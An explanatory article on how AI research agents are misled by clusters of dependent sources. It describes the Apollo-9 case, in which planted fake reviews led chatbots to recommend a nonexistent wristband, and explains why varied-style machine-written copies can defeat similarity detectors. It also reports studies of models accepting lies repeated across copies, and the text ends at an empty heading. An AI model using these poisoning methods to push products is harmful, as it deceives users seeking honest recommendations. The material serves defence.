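# How AI research agents should weigh clusters of mutually citing sources

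## Research agents and sources that repeat one another

An AI research agent is an AI system that plans searches, opens web pages and writes an answer with citations. People use one to avoid reading the pages themselves, so the agent has to decide which pages to believe. Twelve pages that make the same claim are better evidence than one if each writer found it out separately. If the writers copied one another, or all took the claim from one place, the twelve pages may be little better evidence than one. Search results seldom show which has happened.

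### The Apollo-9 wristband

On March 15, 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV used part of its annual consumer-protection show to report on a fitness tracker that did not exist. Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?* (the title asks whether AI models have been "poisoned") reprints CCTV's text, which gives the most detailed account of the events.

In a demonstration for CCTV reporters, an industry insider bought a program that writes promotional articles and posts them online. The insider entered details of an invented smart wristband, the Apollo-9, including "quantum-entanglement" sensors and "black-hole" battery life. The program wrote more than ten articles, with fake user feedback and ratings, and posted two of them to accounts the insider had prepared. Two hours later, the insider asked a chatbot about the Apollo-9. The chatbot consulted one of the articles, repeated the invented features,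 and described the wristband as suitable for older people and health enthusiasts.

The insider explained that planted material worked best when it was plentiful and came from varied angles, so that a model could "cross-verify" it. The program posted eleven more articles over three days: eight "expert reviews", two "industry rankings" and one "user review". The insider then asked for a smart health wristband without naming any product, and two chatbots put the Apollo-9 near the top of their lists.

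This television demonstration was not a controlled experiment, because the question changed along with the number of articles. The first question named a product that only the planted pages mentioned, while the second made it compete with real ones, so the broadcast doesn't show how much of the effect came from eleven pages seeming to agree. But the people who sell this service believe that agreement matters. One of them told CCTV's reporters that the job was to complete the "chain of evidence", so that a model cross-checking information from several parties would put the client first.

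Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the trade of publishing material so that AI systems will retrieve it and recommend what it promotes. Much of it is ordinary marketing. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) gives a market-research estimate of almost 35 billion yuan (US$5.1 billion) for the Chinese industry in 2025, including both honest and dishonest work. The operator of the article-writing program told CCTV that websites charge a few tens of yuan to post an article, so posting eleven would cost several hundred yuan. In June, Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found that sellers were still working after the exposure, under milder labels such as "source management".

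Other established outlets carried the Apollo-9 story, with small differences. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, a China Daily article, says that the reporters invented the wristband and that two models recommended it within hours of more than a dozen articles going up. CCTV's own text says that the insider invented it and that the two recommendations came after three days of posting. CCTV's version is the better guide because the others depend on it. Cheng also includes replies from ByteDance, which said that its chatbot Doubao was unaffected, and Alibaba, which said the same of the "core reasoning capability" of its Qwen model. Alibaba's reply may well be true, but it does not answer the worry, because the practice works on a model whose reasoning is intact. Yao Jinxin, a researcher quoted in an article from the World Internet Conference (2026), described it as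 "contaminating the materials it consults". The Star's story adds that some users were still getting the Apollo-9 as a recommendation a day after the broadcast, though most chatbots have since marked it as fictitious.

So the later behavior of the chatbots has some support beyond the broadcast. The test itself has one origin, however many outlets describe it.

### What a research agent does

*Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, divides a research agent's work into four components: planning queries, acquiring information, managing memory and generating the answer. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) instead describes the work as a loop. At each turn the agent has a research state, which contains its current plan, the evidence so far and its working notes. It picks one of five actions (plan, search, read, analyze, synthesize) and adds the result to the state.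 After the last turn, it writes the answer from whatever the state contains.

A user might ask a research agent for the best wristband for monitoring health. The agent breaks the request into smaller questions, such as which wristbands are on sale and how accurate their sensors are, and turns these into queries. A search engine returns a list of results. In the test environment built for *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), that list holds only titles, addresses and timestamps, and the agent must make a separate request to see the text of a page. The agent opens some of the pages, drops duplicates, settles contradictions, decides which claims to keep, and writes the answer with citations. A single session involves tens to hundreds of retrievals, according to *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues,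 2026).

Source weighting means deciding how far each page should move the agent's conclusion, and it happens mostly when the agent combines its evidence. Luo and colleagues separate that step from retrieval because fetching a bad page and believing it are different failures with different remedies. They write that in most existing systems, the language model judges credibility implicitly, from a source's apparent authority, its timeliness and its consistency with other sources. A group of pages can provide that consistency simply by supporting one another.

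An agent also weights sources earlier and less visibly, when it chooses which search results to open. If it opens five out of fifty, it gives the other forty-five a weight of zero, perhaps because of their titles. The pages it reads first can then shape its later searches. An agent that has just read two reviews of the Apollo-9 may well search for "Apollo-9 accuracy" and find the other nine articles. When it writes, the agent chooses whether to state a claim flatly or attribute it to someone, and how many citations to attach. A reader who sees six citations after a sentence will probably assume that each is a separate reason to believe it.

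### How two pages can be related

Any page, article or paper that states a claim is a *report* of that claim. The report's *origin* is the observation, dataset, document or bare assertion that its claim comes from. Two reports of the same claim may be connected in several ways. A list of search results gives only titles and addresses, so an agent cannot tell from it how two reports are connected, or whether they are.

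One report may cite another as support for a claim, as Bi and colleagues do when they retell the Apollo-9 story and cite the South China Morning Post. But a link between two pages may have nothing to do with the claim, because the writer may have included it for navigation, as an advertisement or to express disagreement.

Copying means reproducing another page's text or claim, with or without credit. The Why Evolution Is True post *Wikipedia is an error multiplier* (2014) describes two Wikipedia editors who tried to verify a term that had its own article. Every use they could find outside Wikipedia traced back to Wikipedia, and the article was deleted. The post adds that whole websites copy Wikipedia and so appear to confirm its errors independently.

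Finally, two reports may draw on the same origin without any contact between their writers. Two journalists who write up the same broadcast have not copied each other and have no reason to cite each other. If the broadcast was wrong, both will be wrong in the same way. *Dependence* is a connection between reports, such as copying or a shared origin, that makes their errors tend to coincide.

Citations and links are the easiest of these relations for a program to collect, but they are unreliable signs of dependence in both directions. A laboratory that repeats an earlier measurement will cite the earlier paper, and its own result is still new evidence. The Apollo-9 articles could be dependent without citing or linking to one another, because one program wrote them all from the same typed-in product details. An agent that looked only for links could have taken them for eleven unconnected pages.

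### Four kinds of cluster

A *source cluster* is a group of sources that cite, link to, copy or otherwise support one another more than they do outside sources. Clusters form for different reasons, and only some of those reasons count against the claims the sources make.

Some clusters are deliberate rings, in which one party or a few cooperating parties produce the agreement so that people will believe it. The Apollo-9 articles are a small example. The Star's story describes a larger one, in which a boiler manufacturer in Qingdao bought a six-month package from a GEO firm. The firm used AI to write articles around the target keywords and posted them through thousands of accounts. During those months, the manufacturer ranked first when people asked AI assistants to recommend boiler brands. Some scholarly journals form similar rings, trading citations to raise their rankings.

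Routine republication is far more common and entirely innocent. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, took its story from The Straits Times in Singapore, and Huanqiu took its text from CCTV's finance channel. Both credit the original. News agencies exist to have their copy reprinted. A reader who sees the credit line knows that several pages rest on one piece of reporting. Republication does harm only when someone counts each page as a separate source, or when the first version contains a mistake that every reprint repeats.

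Unintentional circular reporting is harder to catch, because the claim returns to its original source looking better supported. In 2009, an edit to Wikipedia's article on the Casio F-91W, a digital watch, gave its release year as 1991. The BBC repeated that year in a 2011 article. People who contacted primary sources were repeatedly told 1989, but Wikipedia's editors normally trust secondary sources like the BBC, so its article made the wrong year difficult to remove. The correction held only after KSNV, an American television station, described the error in 2019 and Wikipedia's article cited KSNV in support of 1989. For most of a decade, anyone who checked Wikipedia against the BBC would have found two respected sources repeating the same mistaken edit, and giving more weight to reputable outlets would have made the error worse.

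An honest specialist field can look exactly like a citation ring on a map of who cites whom, with dense links inside and few to the outside. If only thirty people in the world study a genus of deep-sea snail, they will cite one another constantly and get few citations from anyone else. Unlike the members of a ring, they collect new specimens at sea, so many of their papers have origins of their own. Even so, the papers are not fully independent. The researchers may share collections, instruments and teachers, and an error in a standard identification key could run through the whole literature without anyone having done anything improper.

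Real clusters often mix repeated reports with new observations. The coverage of the Apollo-9 mostly republishes a single broadcast, but it also includes at least one new observation, that users were still getting recommendations a day later. An agent would lose that observation if it treated the coverage as one source, and it would count the broadcast many times if it treated every article as independent.

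### Capture, odds and two ways to be wrong

*Capture* occurs when an agent accepts a claim beyond what the underlying evidence warrants because a cluster of sources repeats it. Accepting a claim here means only stating it or basing a recommendation on it. Lian Yunbo, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told Beijing Youth Daily that when a claim is heavily repeated, neatly formatted and apparently well sourced, a model easily turns it into an answer that looks like consensus. Lian also cautioned against calling this "brainwashing", since in most cases the model does not form beliefs as a person does and is only following the material in front of it.

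Under this definition, capture depends on the evidence for a claim, not on whether the claim is true. An agent can be captured by a true claim, and it can accept a false one without being captured if the evidence would have persuaded any careful reader. A gullible answer isn't always a case of capture either. The chatbot that described the Apollo-9 based on a single article was trusting one bad page. The later recommendations, made when eleven more articles were in circulation, are better candidates for capture.

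To say what evidence "warrants" takes a little arithmetic. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The *likelihood ratio* of a report is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the old odds by the ratio gives the new odds. Suppose a reviewer would praise a wristband's sensor 60% of the time if it works and 15% of the time if it does not:

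A reviewer is four times as likely to praise the sensor if it works (60%) as if it doesn't (15%). The praise therefore multiplies the odds that the sensor works by four, from 1:4 to 1:1, which raises the probability from 20% to 50%.

A second page then praises the sensor. If its writer copied the first review, and would have copied it whether or not the sensor works, the second page has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability should stay at 50%. If its writer ran a separate test of the same quality, with errors unrelated to those of the first, the ratio is 4 again, the odds become 4 to 1 and the probability rises to 80%. The agent may see only two pages that agree in either case, so it could wrongly report 80% by counting the copied review as confirmation, or wrongly stay at 50% by dismissing the separate test.

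An agent can easily avoid either error by committing the other. One that counts every cluster as a single page, however large, would have counted the eleven Apollo-9 articles only once, but it would also do this to thirty years of work on the snails. In Cheng's article, Song Xiangqing of the Commerce Economy Association of China proposed a "white list" of trusted sources. A strict list would probably have excluded the insider's accounts, but it would also exclude careful small publishers that nobody had listed yet. It would not have kept out the Casio date, because the BBC would be on almost anyone's list.

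The two errors are also likely to be hardest to tell apart on niche topics. Qing Xiao, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University quoted in The Star's story, warned that manipulation is easiest on such topics, where an AI system has very little data to work with. Honest specialists in these areas often have hardly anyone to cite but each other.

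## What agreement between dependent sources is worth

Two pages that praised the same wristband sensor could justify a probability of 50% or of 80%, depending on whether one writer had copied the other. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proved that no agent can always tell from the pages alone whether this happened. The title refers to Sybil attacks, in which one participant in a computer network poses as many. In Bara's version, a report looks like another source but adds no information about the question beyond the reports the agent already has.

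### Two reports that agree

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a source is right about such claims 70% of the time. If the source supports the claim, the odds that it is true become 7 to 3, a probability of 0.70. A second report that copies the first leaves the probability at 0.70, but a second report from an equally accurate source with unrelated errors multiplies the odds by 7/3 again, to 49 to 9, a probability of 0.845. For any accuracy p, the probability after the second report is p if the report is a copy and p²/(p² + (1 − p)²) if it is independent.

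An agent that sees only the reports gets identical input in both situations, so it must give the same answer in both. The two correct answers are 0.145 apart, so any answer misses at least one of them by at least half that distance, or 0.072. Choosing an answer at random doesn't help, because the average error in at least one of the situations is still 0.072 or more. Bara's proof also assumes the agent knows exactly how accurate each source is, which real agents have to guess.

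The unavoidable error of 0.072 grows with the size of the cluster. Ten agreeing reports of the same quality justify a confidence of 0.70 if nine are copies and 0.9998 if all ten are independent, so the error rises to about 0.15.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but an agent can still do well on average. Suppose the agent knows that half of all second reports are copies. Agreement is then slight evidence of copying, since copies always agree and independent reports sometimes don't. The best answer is 0.753, which is too high when the second report is a copy and too low when it is a separate test, but right on average over many such pairs. An agent therefore gains from knowing how common copying is, and from any clue to where a report came from. Bara accepts that similar wording can be such a clue, but it can't be one that works everywhere.

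### Many reports from one origin

Two reports with a shared origin can be worth more than one, because people misread documents and a second reader can help to correct the first reader's mistakes. Bara's model accounts for this by separating the error in the origin from the errors that readers add.

Suppose a laboratory measures how long a wristband's battery lasts, and its figure is typically off by two hours. Each writer who uses that figure adds an error of their own, typically one hour. The variance of an error is its average squared size, and the variances of unrelated errors add up. The laboratory contributes 4 and the writer 1, so a single page has an error variance of 5. Averaging twelve pages that use the laboratory's figure divides only the writers' part by twelve, which leaves 4 + 1/12, or about 4.08. This reduces the variance by a factor of 5/4.08, or about 1.22. If each writer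 had used a different, independent laboratory, averaging would have reduced it by a factor of twelve.

The general formula needs only the number of pages, m, and the share of each page's error variance that comes from the origin, written ρ (the Greek letter rho). In the example ρ is 4/5, or 0.8. The *effective number of reports* is the number of independent reports that would carry as much information as the dependent ones:

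m_eff = m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

For the twelve battery pages, the effective number is 12/(1 + 0.8 × 11) = 12/9.8, again about 1.22. As m grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which here is 1/0.8 = 1.25, so no number of pages about that one laboratory test could be worth more than 1.25 independent reports.

| Share of error from the origin (ρ) | 2 pages | 12 pages | 100 pages | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
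| 0 | 2 | 12 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 3.75 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.85 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even modest dependence greatly reduces the evidence a large cluster provides. If only a fifth of each page's error comes from the shared origin, a hundred pages provide less evidence than five independent ones.

Bara traces the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling, and credits Clemen and Winkler with a general treatment of experts who share backgrounds, methods or data. Clemen and Winkler point out that the dependence between experts is a separate input from the accuracy of each, so an agent could know the track record of every site it reads and still not know ρ.

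The formula is exact only if the errors follow a bell curve, every page is equally noisy and every pair of pages is equally correlated. Real clusters are less uniform. If three writers had read the laboratory's document and nine sites had copied one of them word for word, the twelve pages would be worth three readings, or 1.15 reports. The ceiling holds more generally because, by a standard result of information theory, reports that derive entirely from one document cannot jointly contain more information about the world than the document does. Bara points out that an AI model that rewrites a page can be an exception, because it may correct or supplement the page from what it learned in training. Its training data are then a second origin, not shown in any citation.

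Agreement on yes-or-no claims works similarly. In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) imagine two friends who both predict a storm. Weather reports are right 80% of the time, and the friends pass them on imperfectly. The first friend's prediction raises the probability of a storm from 50% to 68%. The second raises it to 82% if the friends saw different reports, and to 76% if they saw the same one. The second prediction helps even when the report is the same, because agreement makes it less likely that the first friend garbled it. But no number of friends who saw that same report could raise the probability above 80%.

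The Condorcet jury theorem holds that if jurors vote independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. With eleven independent jurors who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. Dietrich and List pointed out in 2004 that real jurors all hear the same evidence and, as Bara recounts, showed that the guarantee can then fail. If the evidence in a certain kind of trial points to the wrong person one time in ten, a jury of a thousand flawless reasoners will convict the wrong person one time in ten. To lower that error rate, the court needs another piece of evidence rather than more or better jurors.

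### Readers that make the same mistakes

So far we have assumed that readers make mistakes independently. Twelve people will probably misread a document in different ways, but twelve articles that one AI model wrote from it may all contain the same misreading, which averaging them would not remove. The same problem can arise in the notes of twelve copies of a model that a research agent sends to read the document.

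To account for this, Bara adds γ (gamma), the correlation between the errors of any two readers. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Bara estimated γ at 0.719 for a small language model that read the same documents repeatedly. If the errors of the battery pages' writers had been that correlated, the ceiling would have been 1.06 reports instead of 1.25.

The loss from correlated readings is greatest when a document is good and the reading is poor, because that is when a second reading should help most. In Bara's own tests, the origin accounted for only a third of the error and the model's reading for the rest. Repeated readings of one document could have been worth up to 3.0 reports if they had been independent, but the measured correlation lowers that limit to about 1.2.

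Using different models does not fully remove shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of such questions, although neither company had announced any connection. More accurate models also tended to have more correlated errors, so an agent that replaces weak models with strong ones may get less varied readings of its sources.

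These were older models, but the pattern has lasted. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a legal question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the fifteen had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Some of that gap may come from giving weak models a vote, so the 87% figure is better evidence that the models' errors are correlated.

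### Testing the model on AI readers

Bara tested these predictions with more than 20,000 calls to the small language model. The model read short invented memos about the quarterly revenue of invented companies. Each memo gave one part of the revenue directly, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over the previous quarter, so the model had to do arithmetic to estimate the total. Each memo was somewhat wrong about the company's true revenue. Bara knew the true revenue, the error in each memo and the error in each reading, which nobody knows for ordinary web pages. Because the companies were invented, the model also couldn't use outside knowledge. Its guesses were useless when Bara gave it only a company's name.

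The main test compared two ways of combining the model's estimates. The naive method treated every estimate as independent, while the other used the shared-origin formula to account for which estimates came from the same memo. Each method produced ranges meant to contain the true revenue 95% of the time. Coverage is the fraction of ranges that actually contain it.

With one estimate from one memo, the naive method's coverage was 0.940, close to its nominal level. With 32 estimates from the same memo, coverage was 0.263. The extra estimates barely improved accuracy, but the method narrowed its range as if 32 companies' accountants had each reported separately, and its typical error was more than five times the error it calculated. The method that was given the estimates' origins kept its coverage between 0.850 and 0.940.

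Bara tested whether the naive method simply copes badly with large numbers of reports by fixing the number of estimates at sixteen and varying the number of memos behind them. With one memo, naive coverage was 0.400, against 0.860 for the method that knew the origins. The gap closed steadily as the number of memos rose, and with sixteen memos both methods had a coverage of 0.927, so having sixteen reports did no harm when each was a separate piece of evidence.

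Some overconfidence remained even when the origins were known, and Bara traced it to the model's repeated mistakes. Adding the correlation of 0.719 to the formula brought coverage to between 0.940 and 0.953 at every number of reports. Bara tried this correction only after seeing the simpler formula fail, so the result is somewhat weaker evidence than the planned tests, although the correlation came from a separate set of memos. It is still good evidence that an agent needs some idea of how alike its readers are, as well as a list of origins.

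The last experiment tested whether a program could tell from the text which estimates shared an origin. Each case contained four estimates, drawn either from one memo or from four independent ones. Bara kept the estimates but replaced their explanations with stock text, written either in a similar style for all four or in different styles. The program then grouped explanations that read alike and treated each group as one source. Switching from similar to different styles raised the average number of groups by 1.425. Going from one origin to four raised it by 0.040, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Adjusting the program's threshold did not help, because at every setting it either merged at least 84.6% of the pairs that had separate origins or split at least 84.6% of the pairs that shared one.

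That failure was partly built into the test, because the stock text contained no trace of the memo behind it. Real copies often carry traces, such as an odd phrase or a distinctive mistake, that text-similarity detectors can use. Bara calls the design a deliberately artificial stress test, and it doesn't measure how often such a program would fail on ordinary pages. It does show that a forger could evade such a program by having a machine write eight "expert reviews" of one invented wristband in eight different styles.

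These results come from one small model and one kind of arithmetic puzzle, so the figure of 0.719 in particular should not be applied to other models or to news articles. The effect of counting one origin 32 times does apply to any method that assumes independence, because it follows from the arithmetic.

### Whether followers add anything

Philosophers have debated the same problem with people as the sources. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice who knows too little to judge a subject directly should choose between two experts who disagree. One option is to count the other experts on each side. Goldman objected that one side might consist of a guru and followers who believe whatever the guru believes. Similarly, hearing a rumor from four people is no better evidence than hearing it from one if all four accepted it uncritically.

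Goldman's argument uses likelihood ratios. Suppose the novice has already taken the guru's opinion into account and then learns that a follower agrees. The novice should multiply the odds by this ratio:

P(follower agrees, given that the guru is right) / P(follower agrees, given that the guru is wrong)

A blind follower agrees in both cases, so the ratio is 1, as it was for the copied review. A follower who adopts only 40% of the guru's opinions also adds nothing if they adopt 40% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A website that reposts 40% of an agency's stories, choosing whichever fit the page, is probably close to one.

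A follower's agreement adds weight only if the follower is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. Goldman says this can happen if the follower made a separate observation or experiment, or listened to the guru's reasons, looked for objections the guru had missed, and found that none held up. Goldman therefore gives some dependent agreement weight, and thinks that novices can often presume some independence among scientists, who have a habit of criticizing one another.

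Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and offers a qualified defense of deciding by how many people hold each view. People who only repeat an expert may still be good at choosing whom to repeat. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain this with Coady's example of a weather forecaster. The forecaster's followers may be bad at predicting the weather but good at judging forecasters, and if so, their trust is evidence. Coady also objects that Goldman's calculation holds fixed some probabilities that should change as the novice learns more.

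A worked example suggests that Coady is right about the forecaster, and that Goldman's ratio gives the same answer. Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time). When the forecaster predicts rain, the probability of rain rises from 50% to 70%. A neighbor who knows nothing about weather repeats 80% of what good forecasters predict and only 20% of what useless ones predict. If this neighbor repeats the prediction, the probability rises to 82%, because the forecaster is now more likely to be a good one. A second neighbor with the same talent raises it to about 88%. No number of such neighbors can raise it above 90%, because they can only establish that the forecaster is good.

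In Goldman's terms, these neighbors do discriminate. Correct predictions come more often from good forecasters, whom the neighbors are more likely to repeat, so a neighbor repeats 59% of correct predictions and 30% of wrong ones. If the novice already knew that the forecaster was good, the neighbors would add nothing, as Goldman held. The dispute is therefore largely about what the novice knows beforehand. For an agent, a careful specialist's link to an unfamiliar laboratory is some evidence that the laboratory is reliable, but a tenth link to a laboratory the agent already trusts adds very little.

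In *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's later book, Alexandra (2014) accepts this argument for climate science. Even if most climate scientists relied on a few colleagues for some result, they would be well placed to know which colleagues to rely on. Alexandra is less convinced when Coady extends the idea to rumors. Coady argues that people tend to drop implausible rumors and pass on plausible ones, so a rumor usually becomes more credible as it spreads. Alexandra replies that people find plausible whatever fits their existing beliefs. The medieval slander that Jews murdered Christian children, for example, spread widely among people who were ready to believe it.

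Alexandra mentions research in which workplace rumors tended to be accurate and to become more so over time. Coworkers care about the answer, usually have someone nearby who knows the facts, and remember who misled them. Few of these conditions hold for articles that a marketing firm posts through thousands of accounts.

### A repeater who checks first

Jennifer Lackey went further than Coady in a 2013 paper, arguing that even a completely dependent opinion can add support. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains Lackey's argument with an example in which Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If Chad first judged Beth's reliability or looked the answer over, Chad's agreement seems to count for something. If Chad copied blindly, the agreement counts for nothing, but then Chad was not thinking rationally and was never Beth's equal as a source. Lackey concludes that whether Chad used any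 judgment explains these cases, so we don't need a special rule against dependent opinions.

Barnett supposes that Chad has a 50% chance of catching a mistake. In the two-report case, suppose also that Beth is right 70% of the time and that Chad accepts every correct answer and half of the wrong ones. His agreement is then twice as likely if Beth is right, so it raises the odds that she is right from 7:3 to 14:3, a probability of 0.82. Agreement from a completely independent student as accurate as Beth would raise it to 0.845. If Chad catches only one mistake in ten, the probability rises to 0.72, and if he looks the answer over but never changes anything, it stays at 0.70.

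A source that repeats a claim can therefore add anywhere from almost nothing to almost as much evidence as a separate investigation, depending on how likely its writer was to notice an error. An agent has to judge that likelihood for the specific claim as well as the outlet. The BBC would probably catch a wrong death toll much more often than a wrong release year for a digital watch, so its repetition of Wikipedia's date deserved less weight than its general reputation suggests.

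Repeaters who check a claim or use their own judgment are still not independent of one another if their judgments are bound to come out the same way. If ten writers each catch half of all mistakes by separate means, their agreement doubles the odds that the claim is true ten times over. If all ten look the claim up in the same database, they catch the same half, and their agreement doubles the odds only once. Barnett makes this point against Lackey with an example in which millions of people judge a chicken's sex from its strut and one person judges it from its head movements. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody ever misapplies either. The millions say the chicken is male and the one person says it is female. Everyone is perfectly rational, yet an onlooker should consider it an even bet, because the millions all use the same method.

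On Barnett's own account, a second opinion adds nothing if an observer who knew the first could have predicted it with certainty. But an opinion can be unpredictable and still add nothing. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die, copies Beth's answer on any number from one to five, and writes the opposite on a six. Nobody can be sure in advance what Chad will write, but to someone who knows Beth's answer, Chad's shows only whether the roll was a six. A program that produces many versions of one product description, varying the star ratings and complaints at random, does roughly what Chad does.

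Another complication is that an agent on the web sees the writers who repeated a claim but seldom those who considered it and declined to repeat it. Ten repetitions are impressive if only eleven careful writers considered the claim, but if ten thousand did, ten repetitions would be unsurprising even if the claim were false and nearly everyone had noticed. Coady's argument about good judges of experts needs the same correction, since a crowd's endorsement means little without some idea of how many people declined to endorse the claim.

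### Asking the same source twice

Two reports from one source can be better evidence for an agent than two from separate sources, contrary to the usual advice. In the early 2000s, Olsson, and Bovens and Hartmann, studied when agreement among witnesses or repeated readings of an instrument amounts to real corroboration. Bovens and Hartmann found, as Pilditch and colleagues describe, that when nobody is sure an instrument works, a second reading from the same instrument can be better evidence than a reading from a different one.

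A second positive result from the same instrument can be stronger evidence than one from a different instrument, because a broken instrument is unlikely to give two positives in a row. Suppose each instrument has a 20% chance of working perfectly, and otherwise gives a positive result at random 20% of the time. If a hypothesis starts at 50%, one positive result raises its probability to 69%. A second positive raises it to 84% if it comes from another instrument of the same kind, and to 88% if it comes from the same instrument. The repeated positive suggests that the instrument works, which makes both of its results more believable. If the instrument had been fairly trustworthy to begin with, the usual advice to prefer a different instrument would have been right.

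This applies only when the instrument takes a new reading each time, so it doesn't cover copied pages. A second article from the same reviewer can be strong evidence if the reviewer tested the wristband again, but it adds no evidence if the reviewer just rewrote the first article. A bad source must also make errors at random. A paid promoter makes the same false claim every time, so an agent can't judge the promoter's reliability from consistency.

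Pilditch and colleagues also describe a case that their methods cannot settle. Alex and Jessie both predict a storm, but now they tell only Danny, who passes on a single conclusion. The value of that conclusion still depends on whether Alex and Jessie heard the same forecast, but it also depends on how Danny combined their predictions. The usual probability model needs that information as an input and cannot work it out. The conclusion may be sound if Danny noticed the shared forecast and allowed for it, but it is overconfident if Danny counted the forecast twice. Someone who hears only Danny has no second report to compare it with. An agent that relies on a roundup article or an AI-written summary is in the same position.

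## How language models weigh repeated reports

If twelve articles rest on one laboratory test, a model has to identify their shared origin, infer that together they are worth little more than one article, and weight them accordingly in its answer. Experiments published in 2026 show that a model can complete one of these steps and still fail at the next. In the experiments below, researchers put the reports directly into the prompt, so the models did no searching.

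### One report and three reprints

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) gave four models 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each was true. The models could not have learned about these people in training, so the reports in the prompt were almost their only evidence. Two of the models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, are small enough to run on a desktop computer. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are larger commercial models that Google released in 2025.

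Each model judged every claim nine times, with a different presentation each time. One presentation contained the claim alone, and the others added news reports from invented outlets. Two of those with reports also included a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and so a single source. The table gives the share of the 80 lies that each model accepted as true.

| Presentation | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
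|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | ≤ 0.01 | ≤ 0.01 | ≤ 0.01 | ≤ 0.01 |
| One report | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Three identical copies | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Five identical copies | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Ten identical copies | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Three reports in different words | 0.34 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three copies among seven unrelated reports | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
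| Three copies with the one-source note | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Ten copies with the one-source note | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The models accepted lies and true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates because they had no way to tell them apart, so accepting a lie was not necessarily bad reasoning. The clearer mistake is how much more often they accepted a claim after seeing three copies of a report instead of one. Two more outlets printing the same text might add a little evidence, if their editors would have caught a false story, but they raised acceptance from 6% to 71% in Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% in phi4. Neither model accepted a claim after one copy and then rejected it after three.

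Gemini Flash accepted almost any single report, so its acceptance rate had little room to rise. Gemini Pro's rise from 64% to 76% could be chance, but a second version of the test suggests that repetition does affect the model. When the models could also answer "Unsure", Gemini Pro accepted 11% of the lies after one report and 59% after three copies. phi4's rate rose from 33% to 96%, so forcing a yes-or-no answer didn't create the effect.

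Both small models accepted fewer lies after ten copies than after three, so more copies were not always more persuasive. The longer prompt can't explain phi4's drop, because phi4 still accepted 93% of the lies when three copies were mixed with seven unrelated reports. Part of the drop came from answers that ran past the length limit without reaching a verdict, but excluding them, phi4's acceptance would still have been only 61%.

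Knowledge from training offered some protection against lies. phi4 accepted 7% of lies that contradicted facts it had learned, and 24% when it saw three copies of the lie. But it accepted true reports that one of those facts had changed about as rarely, at 5% for a single report and 20% for three copies.

### Outlets, wording and notes

Metales and colleagues varied the prompt further to find out what had persuaded the models. When the three copies came from one outlet instead of three, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the lies and phi4 accepted 62%. Llama 3.2 was therefore responding to the number of outlet names, and phi4 to both the names and the repetition. phi4 and Gemini Pro were less likely to accept identical copies from Reuters, AP and BBC News than from invented outlets, perhaps because three rival outlets would not normally publish the same text.

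Gemini Pro was more sensitive to wording, and accepted every lie after three differently worded reports. Some sensitivity to wording is reasonable, since reporters who work separately seldom write the same sentences, but nothing in the test made those reports independent. Adding a note that the three reports were rewrites of one story lowered Gemini Pro's acceptance rate to 36%.

The models differed most in how they responded to the note stating that the copies were one source. The note had no significant effect on Llama 3.2 or phi4. It had a weak effect on Gemini Flash with three copies and a strong effect with ten. Gemini Pro stopped accepting the lies altogether when given the note. It also almost stopped when the prompt contained only a table tracing each report to the same wire-story number, so it evidently treated the shared number as a reason for doubt without being told to.

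A model that counts sources should give three reprints of one story at least as much weight as one report. Gemini Pro accepted 64% of the lies after one report, but none after three reports with a note saying they were reprints. With the note, it also rejected every true claim about an invented person. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning instead of using it to count sources. A false note that the copies were independent didn't significantly raise any model's acceptance. Notes therefore only made Gemini Pro more skeptical, which protects against lies but could also make it reject real news that was mistakenly labeled as reprints.

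Models also act on source labels that nobody has checked. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that nine models adopted wrong answers to arithmetic questions more often when the prompt attributed them to a software tool than when they came from the user. The user could get some of the same effect by writing that a calculator had shown the answer. A forger could presumably do something similar by adding a line about "independent testing" to a page.

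### Repetition against credibility

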